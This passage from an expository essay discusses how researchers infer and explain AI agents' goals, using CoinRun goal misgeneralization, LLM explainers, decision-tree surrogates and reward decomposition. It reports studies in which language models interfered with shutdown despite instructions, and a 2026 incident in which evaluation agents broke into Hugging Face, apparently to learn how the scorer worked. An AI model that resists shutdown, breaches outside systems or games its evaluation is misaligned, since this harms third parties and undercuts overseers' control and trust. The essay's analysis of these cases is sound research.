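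Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random. The agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. This is evidence that the coin was not its goal, but the agent could still have been heading for the end wall. The researchers tested this third possibility by making the wall permeable.

| Possible goal | Coin at the right end | Coin elsewhere | Permeable end wall |
|---|---|---|---|
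| Get the coin | runs to the end | goes to the coin | goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | runs to the end | runs to the end | stops at the wall or returns to it |
| Move right | runs to the end | runs to the end | keeps going through the wall |
| What the agent did | ran to the end | usually ran to the end | went through in all 114 cases |

Inferring the agent's goal from its own value estimates would have given the wrong answer. The training method uses an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Someone who inferred the goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stay at the wall, but the actor continued past it. The actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, so no single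 goal described the whole agent.

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Their formal definition separates this from incompetence by comparing how likely the observed run would be under a goal-directed agent with some reward and under a policy with no particular goal. In a small gridworld, one policy went to the goal's old square after the goal had moved, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. Another policy had memorised a single route and got stuck when its starting point changed, and its probability of being goal-directed was 0.0674.

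The calculation needs a list of possible goals, a prior probability for each, and a model of how a goal-seeking agent behaves. Armstrong and Mindermann say nobody can derive these kinds of assumptions from watching an agent. In the gridworld, every accessible square could be a goal, so the list was easy to write. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior is generally hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

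The other games in their study show how easily a sensible explanation can be wrong. In one, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. An observer could not have told from its behaviour in training whether the colour or the shape mattered. In another game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. The obvious explanation in training would have been "It is fetching the key so that it can open a chest", but the agent had come to collect keys whether or not it needed them.

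### What followed from the coin

Langosco and colleagues tested more varied training as a remedy. When only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent became much more likely to go for a moved coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later paper with a similar title, replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues' agent needed more variety in a maze where the target was a piece of cheese. It kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

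*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, shows how a success rate can mislead people about an agent's goal. An agent trained with the coin at the right end still got the coin in 59.13% of levels when it was moved, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so most of the successes needed no interest in coins. Someone who saw only the first figure might say that the trained agent wanted the coin and was a little clumsy. The paper suggests that the 3.63-percentage-point difference came from the trained agent's skill at staying alive and not getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues' agent also missed the coin slightly less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have. In both cases, a faint attraction to the coin is hard to rule out, and "goes right, with a slight preference for coins" may be the best description available.

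The 2023 paper also reports a fix: the agent generalised correctly when it continued learning in the new levels without any information about rewards. But the robot arms that later, in 2026, reached for the place where the butter used to be made much the same mistake as the original game-playing agent, substituting a location for an object.

An experimenter can resolve the ambiguity in CoinRun by moving the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this kind of ambiguity "experimental", a term borrowed from inverse reinforcement learning, because the two goals lead to different behaviour in some situations that the agent hasn't yet encountered. Rearranging the maze can't resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping, since a perfect planner would behave the same way under R and R′ in every arrangement.

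### Agents that resisted being shut down

For language-model agents, the rival explanations can be more alarming. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. As Thorstad (2026) describes the set-up in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a model solves a list of maths problems and has to request each one. Partway through, it learns that the next request will shut it down. Some models interfered with the shutdown and went on to the remaining problems. The explanations "it wants to finish the task" and "it wants to stay switched on" both predict this behaviour.

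Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. He doesn't find this very surprising, since the models had orders to complete a task and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Resistance under explicit instructions to allow shutdown is harder to dismiss. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, an earlier post on the experiments, lists increasingly firm wordings of that instruction. One asks the model to allow a shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". A firmer one puts the demand in capital letters, and the firmest adds that it takes priority over any other instruction. Clearer wording reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate it.

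In the later results Thorstad gives, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3 when the user's message asked the model to comply with shutdown, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the message said to comply even if shutdown interrupted its task. It fell to 2% only when the message said that complying with shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Schlatter and colleagues report a still higher figure, with some models interfering with shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. They also found that models were consistently less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, where a developer sets standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. This may partly explain the gap between the two sets of figures. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a small replication in which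 OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, even though its system prompt told it to allow shutdown.

Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team had offered a more prosaic explanation in 2025, that the models had conflicting orders to solve the problems and to accept shutdown, without a clear indication of which came first. In the team's version of the environment, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 84% of 1,000 episodes when told to allow a shutdown. When the team stated clearly that this order outranked all others and spelled out what complying involved, the model complied every time. Thorstad reports that these changes eliminated resistance in all three models the team tested. This held even when the models learned that the shutdown would wipe them and make way for a more capable system.

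Changing the wording shows that instructions matter, but changing the timing tests motive more directly. The DeepMind team also sent the shutdown order after the model had submitted its answers, when shutdown could no longer interrupt the task. All three models complied in every episode. A model strongly motivated to keep running for its own sake should have resisted then too.

The two research groups propose similar motives. ScienceAlert reports that Palisade Research, where Schlatter and colleagues did the work, also proposed a drive to complete tasks rather than a will to survive. The groups disagree about how much of the resistance unclear wording explains. The DeepMind team thought the resistance looked like an accident caused by ambiguous orders, but Schlatter and colleagues' results show that some models disregard an order that most readers would find clear enough. Both can be right,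 because the DeepMind team didn't test Grok 4, the model that needed the firmest wording.

### A means or an end

It may be a mistake to choose between task completion and self-preservation, because a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths is preserving itself for the sake of the task. Thorstad discusses the general idea, known as instrumental convergence. Some things, including continued operation, help with a very wide range of goals, so agents with quite different goals may pursue them. On this view, evidence that the model was trying to complete its task is not reassuring, since almost any task would give it the same reason to avoid shutdown.

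Thorstad sets out a theorem to this effect by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Suppose an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen without the press will reliably try to prevent it, even if the agent has no attachment to survival. One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it has interfered with the button. A model that takes seriously an instruction to allow shutdown has a reason to care whether it has interfered, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

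Thorstad also points out that an agent may have several goals. Staying on might help with the maths but conflict with doing what the user wants, and what the agent does depends on how much weight it gives each goal. This fits the experiments fairly well, since the agents usually prioritised finishing the task when the instructions were vague and obedience when they were clear.

An agent may value continued operation as a means to finishing its current task or for its own sake. The trial with the late shutdown order separates these motives, and it provides evidence against a strong preference for staying on for its own sake in the three models. They could still have a weak preference that gives way to any clear order. Full compliance under firm instructions can't rule this out either, because it shows that obedience outweighed any competing motive but gives little evidence of what that motive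 was. The DeepMind team accepted that a mild preference might remain.

A third explanation, which neither side of this argument relies on, is that a model might resist shutdown because it believes the user wants it to. Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning text raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, and a model that believed this could behave just as a defiant one would.

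Thorstad draws a cautious conclusion. The experiments involved one task, with no serious harm at stake, and the trouble that persisted under clearer instructions occurred mostly in one of the thirteen models. The explanation with the best experimental support is that the models in these trials were trying to finish the task they thought they had, and the results can be explained without assuming that they also wanted to survive.

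### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was not a planned experiment, so investigators had to infer the agents' motive afterwards. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research. They concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

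Explaining an agent's behaviour by its goal can depend on knowing its beliefs, including false ones. Before the attack, some of the agents had worked out how to produce the data that each task required. An agent that wanted only the right answer could have submitted it. The agents held back because they believed that the scorer would read their records and disqualify an answer obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, they were mistaken, and OpenAI ran no such check. An observer who knew how the scoring worked, and assumed that the agents knew too, would have found their behaviour baffling or guessed at some other goal.

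The evidence for the belief itself comes from the agents' reasoning text. METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included this text, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. To study motives, the investigators had AI agents analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most new agents joined, and tag every reason each one expressed. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records of work. At least 86 therefore had both tags, so the tags alone can't show which motive mattered more. The analysis then assigned each agent one primary motive, which was the scorer for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. METR adds that these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

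METR acknowledges that the investigators didn't have time to inspect the classifications carefully. They had delegated the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The agents in the sample all joined when the attack was well under way, and those that started it may have had other reasons. The analysis also assumes that the reasoning text is a fair guide to why the agents acted, and that assumption needs testing.

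Several agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. But many of them believed they had already disqualified themselves, and one reasoned that its own prospects might be close to zero. An agent in that position gives up very little, so its sacrifice is weaker evidence that it cared about more than its own score. An OpenAI researcher also noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so habit may explain some of their apparent generosity.

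A direct test of the main finding would put agents back in the same situation and tell some of them how the scorer worked. If those agents lost interest in Hugging Face while the others didn't, that would be strong evidence that the scorer was the motive. METR could not run this test on the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. METR did have access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but a result from Sol wouldn't establish what had motivated the other model. The investigation's agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have gone further in different circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants full investigations of such incidents to cover both questions.

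## Explanations another model writes from observed behaviour

METR's investigators had a language model read what the agents had written and name their motives. But many agents, such as policies trained to play games or steer robots, produce only actions, so an explanation in words has to come from elsewhere. Researchers have been building systems to write these explanations since at least 2017. All of the explanations are post hoc, and most are based on a record of what the agent observed and did.

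### Templates and borrowed rationales

Early systems filled in blanks. Hayes and Shah's 2017 explainer for robot controllers gathered statistics on when a policy chose each action and put them into fixed sentence patterns. For the robot at the junction, the output might be "I turn left when the key is in the left corridor." A template can't produce a claim that its designer didn't provide for, which limits its mistakes but makes the text stiff. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, criticise templates for this lack of expressiveness. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who tested robot arms.)

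In *Rationalization*, Harrison and Ehsan (2017) described a system that translated an agent's states and actions into what a person might have said after making the same move. For a later version, described in *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) recorded people playing Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The game paused for ten seconds after each move while the player explained it aloud. They then trained a neural network to produce such explanations from the board, the frog's position, the latest move and the number of lives left. For one downward move by a trained agent, the network produced "I had to move back so that I do not fall off."

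The reasons in these sentences come from the human players. If two agents make the same move on the same board, the network receives the same input, even if they chose the move in different ways.

Ehsan and colleagues built one version of the network that used only the squares around the frog, which were enough for an agent to play well, and another that used the whole board. The second version's explanations could refer to a log that the agent had never observed. Where the context allowed, participants preferred detailed rationales, which the whole-board version was designed to produce. Ehsan and colleagues write that rationales don't necessarily reveal how the agent decided, and they accept this in return for speed and language that non-experts can follow.

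Large language models can write a fluent explanation of almost any move from a description of it, so researchers no longer need to record human players. However, the description doesn't rule out reasons that sound sensible but are wrong.

### A tree between the policy and the words

Zhang and colleagues try to constrain the language model with a surrogate, a simpler model that copies the policy's choices. Theirs is a decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions about the state that ends in an action. The method has four steps:

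1. Train a tree to copy the policy. This happens once for each agent.
2. For the state to be explained, follow the tree from its first question to the action. The questions and answers along the way form the decision path.
3. Turn the path into text with simple templates, giving lines such as "room (3, 4) is unexplored".
4. Give a language model a description of the environment, a note on what the path means, some worked examples, the path and the action, and ask it for an explanation.

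The first step looks for the tree π̂ that disagrees least with the agent:

π̂ = arg min E[L(s,a,π)]

Here π ranges over the permitted trees, a is the agent's action in state s, and L is a penalty for choosing differently. If a tree is trained only on the agent's own runs, one wrong move can take it into states the agent never visited, where it has no examples to copy. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the DAgger algorithm, which lets the tree act, records what the agent would have done in the states the tree reached, and adds those actions to the training data.

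They describe the method as needing only observed states and actions, but DAgger also requires a way to run the policy on demand. This extra access is an advantage, because the tree learns something about what the agent would do in situations it didn't reach by itself.

The causal language enters at the last step, when the language model is prompted. In an earlier version of the method, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 that the agent chooses to look at a subset of features, and that the path through the tree contains them. This is true of the tree but may not be true of the agent, because a tree can copy every recorded choice while testing a feature that the policy ignores, such as the lamp instead of the key. In their paper, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, they make the weaker claim that the agent "may" have reasoned with these rules, because the tree is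 an approximation.

### Two strategies behind the same move

Zhang and colleagues tested the 2025 version mainly in a search-and-rescue game with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic heals victims, some of whom lie under the rubble. The researchers wrote the agents' policies by hand. Searching agents explore every room before they clear rubble or heal anyone, while rescuing agents deal with rubble and victims as they find them. Because the researchers knew each agent's rules, they could mark an explanation right or wrong, which is rarely possible with a neural network. Using hand-written rules also favours the method, since a decision tree can copy them fairly easily.

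The most informative cases are states where both strategies call for the same move now but different moves next. An engineer going east, for example, might be heading for an unexplored room or a pile of rubble. GPT-4 explained such moves given the tree path, a sample of the agent's past states and actions, or neither. A human expert scored 20 explanations for each combination, and GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict the agent's next action.

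| Agent | Extra input for GPT-4 | Strategy correct | Specific goal correct | Next action correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Tree path | 90% | 35% | 90% |
| Searching | Past behaviour | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Searching | Neither | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Rescuing | Tree path | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Rescuing | Past behaviour | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| Rescuing | Neither | 70% | 75% | 80% |

Without the path, GPT-4 assumed that the agent was rescuing, even when given examples of the agent doing something else. This explains its respectable scores for the rescuing agent, which are therefore weak evidence that it inferred anything from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann would expect GPT-4 to rely on its own assumption about the agent's goal in this way.

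The path corrected GPT-4's account of the strategy, but GPT-4 often still named the wrong goal. For the searching agent, it named the wrong destination in 65% of the ambiguous cases but predicted the next action correctly in 90%. When the same agent was more than one step from its destination, GPT-4 named the right goal in 25% of cases and the right next action in 95%. A correct prediction of the next action is therefore poor evidence that the stated goal is true. GPT-4 probably got the goal wrong because the searching agent's path tests whether many different rooms have been explored, and several unexplored rooms can fit the results.

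A third agent followed a fixed route and ignored rubble, victims and unexplored rooms. When given examples of the agent's past behaviour, GPT-4 predicted its next move at least 60% of the time but never gave a correct reason. It had detected that the agent moved north and south, and that an agent in the top row can't go further north. When given the tree path, GPT-4 identified the fixed route in 80% of cases but predicted the next move less accurately.

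A correct explanation can also be of little help in predicting the agent's next action. When the rescuing agent was about to reach its goal, the path-based explanations identified its strategy and goal in all 20 cases, but the predicted next action was right in only 40%. The path covers the agent's current choice, which no longer matters once the agent has cleared the rubble.

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rank explanations that four language models wrote for three games. GPT-4o usually ranked the path-based explanations first. For GPT-4's Pac-Man explanations, however, it judged the version with neither input the most correct in 40% of cases, compared with 32% for the path-based version.

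### What language models expect of an agent

GPT-4's bias towards rescuing seems to be an instance of a more general problem. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* that language models can't yet fully model another agent by inference alone, partly because their existing beliefs about the best behaviour interfere.

In a 2024 preprint, *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues gave language models part of an agent's history and asked them to predict its next action, or to work out which action had taken it from one state to another. They also asked which state of the environment would follow an action and which had come before it. The agents performed seven tasks, including balancing a pendulum and moving objects with a robot arm.

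In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the models predicted the agent's action more often than the one time in three expected from guessing. They did worse in tasks with more complicated states and actions. A longer history usually helped, but the benefit levelled off and sometimes reversed, so giving an explainer more of the log won't necessarily help it understand the agent better.

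In another test, Lu and colleagues asked each model to judge a proposed next action in MountainCar. They compared the judgements with what the agent had done, and separately with a human reviewer's opinion. GPT-3.5 matched the agent 67% of the time and the reviewer 60%, while the smaller Llama 3 model scored 52% and 40%. Lu and colleagues attributed the gaps between the two measures to the agent's occasional illogical moves, which the reviewer marked as wrong although the agent had made them. Explanations that assume sensible behaviour are least likely to be right about these moves, which are the ones that most need explaining.

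The models in these tests are several generations old, and current ones very probably predict better. But a model can know more about how to do a task well without knowing how a particular agent does it badly, so I don't expect this bias to disappear as fast as the arithmetic errors.

### What 29 readers made of the explanations

Zhang and colleagues also tested the search-and-rescue explanations on 29 people. Each participant watched an agent move without knowing its strategy, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. Participants predicted significantly better with path-based explanations than with none, with a bare template version of the path, or with explanations based on samples of past behaviour. They did about as well with explanations by a human expert, although the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

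Readers' predictions of the agent's next move are better evidence than satisfaction ratings, because they can be checked against what the agent does. Participants' ratings showed no significant preference for the path-based explanations over the sample-based ones, although the path-based ones had helped them more. In interviews, some acknowledged that a sample-based explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it at least as much, because it could have been true of an agent with a different policy.

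The participants also marked statements that they thought were false or illogical. Their marks had no significant relation to the real errors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect false statements in these explanations, but the estimate is too imprecise to settle this. The odds of a mark were 1.62 times as high when an explanation contained a real error, with a standard error that implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.3 to 10. Readers could be very bad at spotting errors or rather good at it, so a developer has no grounds for relying on them to catch mistakes.

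Real errors in the explanations didn't significantly reduce the accuracy of participants' predictions either. This is less surprising given that GPT-4 had also predicted the searching agent's next move from explanations that named the wrong room.

### Summaries of a whole policy

Someone deciding whether to use a robot wants to know how it generally behaves, and explanations of single moves are a slow way to find out. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to summarise an agent's whole policy, and *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to longer and more complex games.

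A simple program first turns every observation and action into words. For most of the agents, the researchers record 50 episodes and give the text to GPT-4 Turbo with a description of the task. When a log is too long, the model summarises parts of it and then summarises the summaries. Its output varies between attempts, so the researchers generate several candidates, measure how far each one's meaning lies from the average, and keep one at a middling distance. This should filter out an invented detail that occurs in only one candidate, but it can't remove an assumption that they all share.

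The summaries picked up real differences between the agents. One of the three agents that had to unlock a door could see only a 3 × 3 patch of the grid, and its summary described an agent that followed the wall on its right and reacted only to nearby objects. Graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched two-minute videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. With half marks for partial matches, the model's summaries covered 84% of the students' points on average, and the students accepted 84% of the model's points.

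These experts had only watched the agents, so their agreement shows that the summaries describe the behaviour well, not that the policies work as described. They all rejected the claim "The agent frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles", which is about what the agent attends to and would be hard to confirm from a video. Another summary described an agent's avoidance of lava as "demonstrating awareness of environmental hazards". A summary of the CoinRun agent's training levels would very likely have described the agent as seeking the coin, and experts watching the same runs would probably have agreed.

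The researchers recruited 200 people for the user study and analysed the answers of 192. Participants compared the written summaries with highlight videos that an algorithm had assembled from important and varied moments, and 75.5% preferred the text. One wrote that an agent seemed to turn at random corners and that "The summary explains why." Another, whose comment appears in the 2025 version, believed that the agent's code included a maze strategy of always turning right at a wall. The agent had learned its policy from rewards, without anyone writing such a strategy, and the rule was GPT-4 Turbo's description of the resulting behaviour.

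Participants then had to match a summary to the right agent from three short videos. They did better than chance with both formats, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats for any of the three agents. For the short-sighted agent, people who had read the text were more confident but not significantly more accurate. Admoni (2026) acknowledges in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* that the more abstract and fluent a summary becomes, the harder it is to tell whether it is faithful.

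### Narratives from execution logs

Agents built on language models leave much fuller records, including their searches, the pages they received and often their own notes. These logs can be too long for a language model to read at once. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, September 2026) presents a way to turn them into narratives that a reader can check.

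Suppose a user asks an agent which of two bridges opened first. A language model splits the request into requirements, here the opening year of each bridge. For each step in the log, it then proposes answers to three questions about each requirement:

- Does the agent treat it as settled?
- Is there evidence for it in the agent's own text?
- Is there evidence for it from outside, such as a web page?

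Every "yes" has to point to an entry in the log. Ordinary code discards proposals with invalid pointers and assigns one of eight labels, one for each combination of answers. If the agent moves on to the second bridge without any evidence about the first, the label is "ungrounded". If a page has supplied the year but the agent carries on as though it hadn't, the label is "missed external evidence". A language model then writes the narrative from this structured report, with instructions to add nothing.

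One of the three answers, whether the agent treats a requirement as settled, is still a guess, because the method infers it from what the agent does next. An agent that moves on to the second bridge may think it has found the first bridge's year, or it may have stopped looking for it.

Vineis and colleagues ran the method on 548 logs of question-answering agents, and a person worked through 32 of them by hand for comparison. On average, the method's reports reproduced 81.6% of the hand-made entries, counting an entry only if every detail was correct. When the same language model filled in the whole report from a single prompt, it reproduced 6.1%. The model was the fairly small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so a stronger one might narrow the gap.

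The simplest alternative is to give a language model the log and ask for an explanation. Human raters thought that 73% of the resulting narratives contained the essential information, but they rejected 46% outright as unfaithful to the log. A second language model, acting as a judge, approved the overall quality of 83% of the 23 direct narratives that both it and the human raters assessed, while the human raters approved 22%. This gap is another reason for caution about METR's classification of motives, which a language model also made.

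### Accurate about the log, wrong about the decision

In this work, an explanation counts as faithful if it matches the log, even if it gets the cause wrong. Suppose the log shows that the agent opened a page giving 1932 as the year the first bridge opened, and then used 1932 in its answer. The explanation "The agent used 1932 because the page gave that year" matches the log. But the agent's language model may have learned the year in training and might have used it whatever the page contained.

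Vineis and colleagues' method would give the same label in both cases, because it depends only on the log. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to run the agent again with a page that gives 1942. If the agent still uses 1932, the page was not the reason.

Vineis and colleagues acknowledge that their method can explain only what the log records, so incomplete logs limit it. Even a complete log wouldn't establish why the agent acted as it did, because that depends on what would have happened under different conditions. A narrative might also misreport the log, for example by getting the number of searches wrong, and still be right that the page determined the answer.

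The decision tree gives somewhat better evidence about causes than a log does, because its training data includes the policy's outputs in states outside the original runs. This helps only if those states separate the possible causes, for example by putting the key and the lamp on different sides.

### Faithful enough for what?

Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations are not guaranteed to describe the agent's actual decision process. They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, and that how faithful depends on the purpose and the audience. People have only rough ideas of what other people, pets and robots are thinking, but these ideas still help them plan.

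This is right for some purposes. A medic working with the searching engineer may want to know whether the engineer will clear the rubble now or explore first. The strategy answers that, and in their results the explanations got the strategy right in 90% of the ambiguous cases. A medic who has to decide which room to wait in needs the specific goal. The explanations' 35% accuracy on goals is too low for that, so the same explanation could mislead this medic.

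The comparison with pets leaves out the years of wrong guesses from which a dog's owner has learned. A generated explanation of an unfamiliar agent has no such history, so somebody has to check its predictions against what the agent does, in conditions like those where people will rely on it. Asking readers whether they find the explanation useful isn't enough, since some readers liked explanations they knew didn't fit the agent's behaviour.

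A reviewer facing hundreds of steps can use a narrative of the agent's log to find where the agent went ahead without evidence, then follow its pointer to the original log entry. This use hardly depends on knowing the agent's reasons. If the narrative is wrong, the reviewer will often find out by reading the entry.

The defence fails when someone plans to change the agent or its surroundings. An engineer who wrongly believes that a robot follows the key will expect it to keep working when somebody moves the lamp.

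## Why the agent chose one action rather than another

Explaining why a robot turned left rather than right requires knowing how its policy rated the right turn. The explanation "to fetch the key" doesn't include that rating, and a log of the run can't either, because the robot never turned right.

When an agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, a useful explanation of its choice has to show what makes up the difference between the Q-values. Saying that a robot turned left because Q(s, left) was greater than Q(s, right) is true, but it tells the user little more than that the robot preferred left.

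A user who asks "why not the right-hand corridor?" has the whole route in mind as the foil, but Q(s, right) is the value of turning right once and then following the policy, which may mean turning straight back. Suppose the robot reaches the key on its sixth action by the left corridor and on its tenth by the right, with a discount factor of 0.9. The full right-hand route then has a value of 0.9⁹, about 0.39. But a robot that turned right could step back to the junction and take the left corridor, reaching the key on its eighth action, so Q(s, right) is 0.9⁷, about 0.48.

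### Splitting the value by type of reward

Many reward functions are sums of quite different things. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, mention the video game Dota 2, where the reward adds up more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. Ordinary training mixes them into one number. Reward decomposition keeps them apart, so that the agent learns a separate Q-value for each reward type c:

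Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

The difference between two actions a and b is then a sum of differences, one for each type:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = Σ [Q_c(s,a) − Q_c(s,b)]

Here is an invented example for the robot at the junction.

| Reward type | Left | Right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress towards the key | 8.0 | 7.5 | +0.5 |
| Battery | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Collision risk | −0.5 | −2.0 | +1.5 |
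| Total | 6.5 | 5.0 | +1.5 |

The left turn's total is 1.5 higher. Both turns would total 7.0 without collision risk, whereas left would still lead by 1.0 without progress. The explanation "It turned left to fetch the key" refers to progress, which has the highest value of any reward type for both turns but did not determine the choice.

A reader can take in three rows at a glance, but probably not ten, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation. The first step is to add up the disadvantages of the chosen action, which here total 0.5, all from the battery. The second is to find the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh this total. Collision risk is enough alone, while progress only equals the total. A further step picks out the disadvantages that make those advantages necessary, here the battery. The resulting explanation, which no longer includes the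 key, is that the robot turned left because the lower risk of collision outweighed the extra battery use.

If the agent actually chooses by adding up these values and taking the highest total, an experimenter can delete the collision row, redo the sum and see whether the choice changes. The experimenter is then intervening on the decision itself, which isn't possible with a surrogate or a log.

The result applies only to the agent as trained. Each Q_c estimates future reward under the current policy, which avoids collisions. An agent trained without a collision penalty would have learned other routes, and its values for progress and battery would differ too. The table also doesn't show why the network gave the right turn a value of −2.0. The cause could have been a person in the corridor or a harmless shadow.

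### When the parts are wrong

The separate values can mislead if each one is learned in isolation. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested an earlier method of this kind, called HRA, in a gridworld with cliffs, gold and treasure. In the cell directly below the treasure, the correct move was up, but the HRA agent moved right, hit a wall, and stayed there until the episode ended.

The agent's decomposed values showed why it kept moving into the wall. Moving up would collect the treasure and end the episode. Any other move left time to fetch some gold first, so its gold component was higher and its treasure component about the same. Each component was calculated as if the agent would afterwards pursue that component's own reward. But after hitting the wall, the agent was still in the same cell, where the components added up to the same totals, so it moved into the wall again.

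Such values explained the agent's choice even though they didn't match what the policy went on to earn. Juozapaitis and colleagues regard them as poor material for explanations because of that mismatch. But the agent hit the wall because the gold component of its value for that action was too high, and the researchers found the fault by looking at that component.

Their own method makes all the components assume the same future. After each step, it finds the next action a⁺ with the highest total value and moves every component towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of that action:

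Q_c(s,a) → r_c + γQ_c(s′,a⁺)

The researchers prove that the components converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but the network's errors fell almost to zero in the gridworld, where the researchers could calculate the correct values.

The labels are another weak point, because a designer has to choose the reward types before training and an explanation can use only those. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent received rewards only for coins, yet its value estimates were highest at the end wall. A decomposed version would have labelled that value "coin", and a reader would have concluded that the agent was seeking the coin.

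CoinRun raises a second difficulty because the actor chose the moves, while the critic supplied the values. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the technique to a broad class of actor-critic agents, to help designers whose agents fail to learn. Examining the critic suits that purpose because the critic guides training. Its values are less reliable as an explanation of a single action, because the actor may have learned something different.

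The evidence that these explanations help readers is encouraging but limited. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) found in two user studies that decomposed values were more useful for identifying an agent's priorities than a summary of its behaviour in decisive moments. The summary also helped when two agents' preferences differed only slightly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says only that explanations of this kind "may help laypeople", and adds that acting on them takes further explanatory steps.

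### Comparing what would have happened

Most users would rather hear what events an action is expected to lead to than how much reward it is expected to earn. Researchers seem to agree, since among methods that explain actions by expected outcomes, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 16 that describe future states and 10 that describe future rewards.

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, let the user supply the foil. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with traps, a forest and a monster. The user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. Their proposed method has four steps:

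1. Turn the foil into a policy by adding a bonus to the agent's Q-values for the actions in the question.
2. Simulate both policies from the current state, using a model of how the environment responds.
3. Translate the simulated states into terms such as "next to the monster" or "in the forest".
4. Report the consequences that occur under the agent's policy but not under the foil.

The bonus fades as the simulated agent gets further from its starting state, so the agent follows the user's suggestion for a while and then returns to its usual behaviour. A large enough bonus stops the robot from turning right and coming straight back, and keeps it in the right-hand corridor long enough to test the suggestion fairly.

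An accurate simulation produces a list of real differences between the actions' consequences, but the list doesn't show which differences affected the agent's choice. In the maze, going left might let the robot reach the key two steps sooner and also take it past a lamp. The list would be the same whether or not the robot was drawn to lamps. If the environment's exact rules are unknown, the method uses a separate model trained to predict what happens. The listed consequences are then that model's predictions, which need not correspond to anything in the agent's own network.

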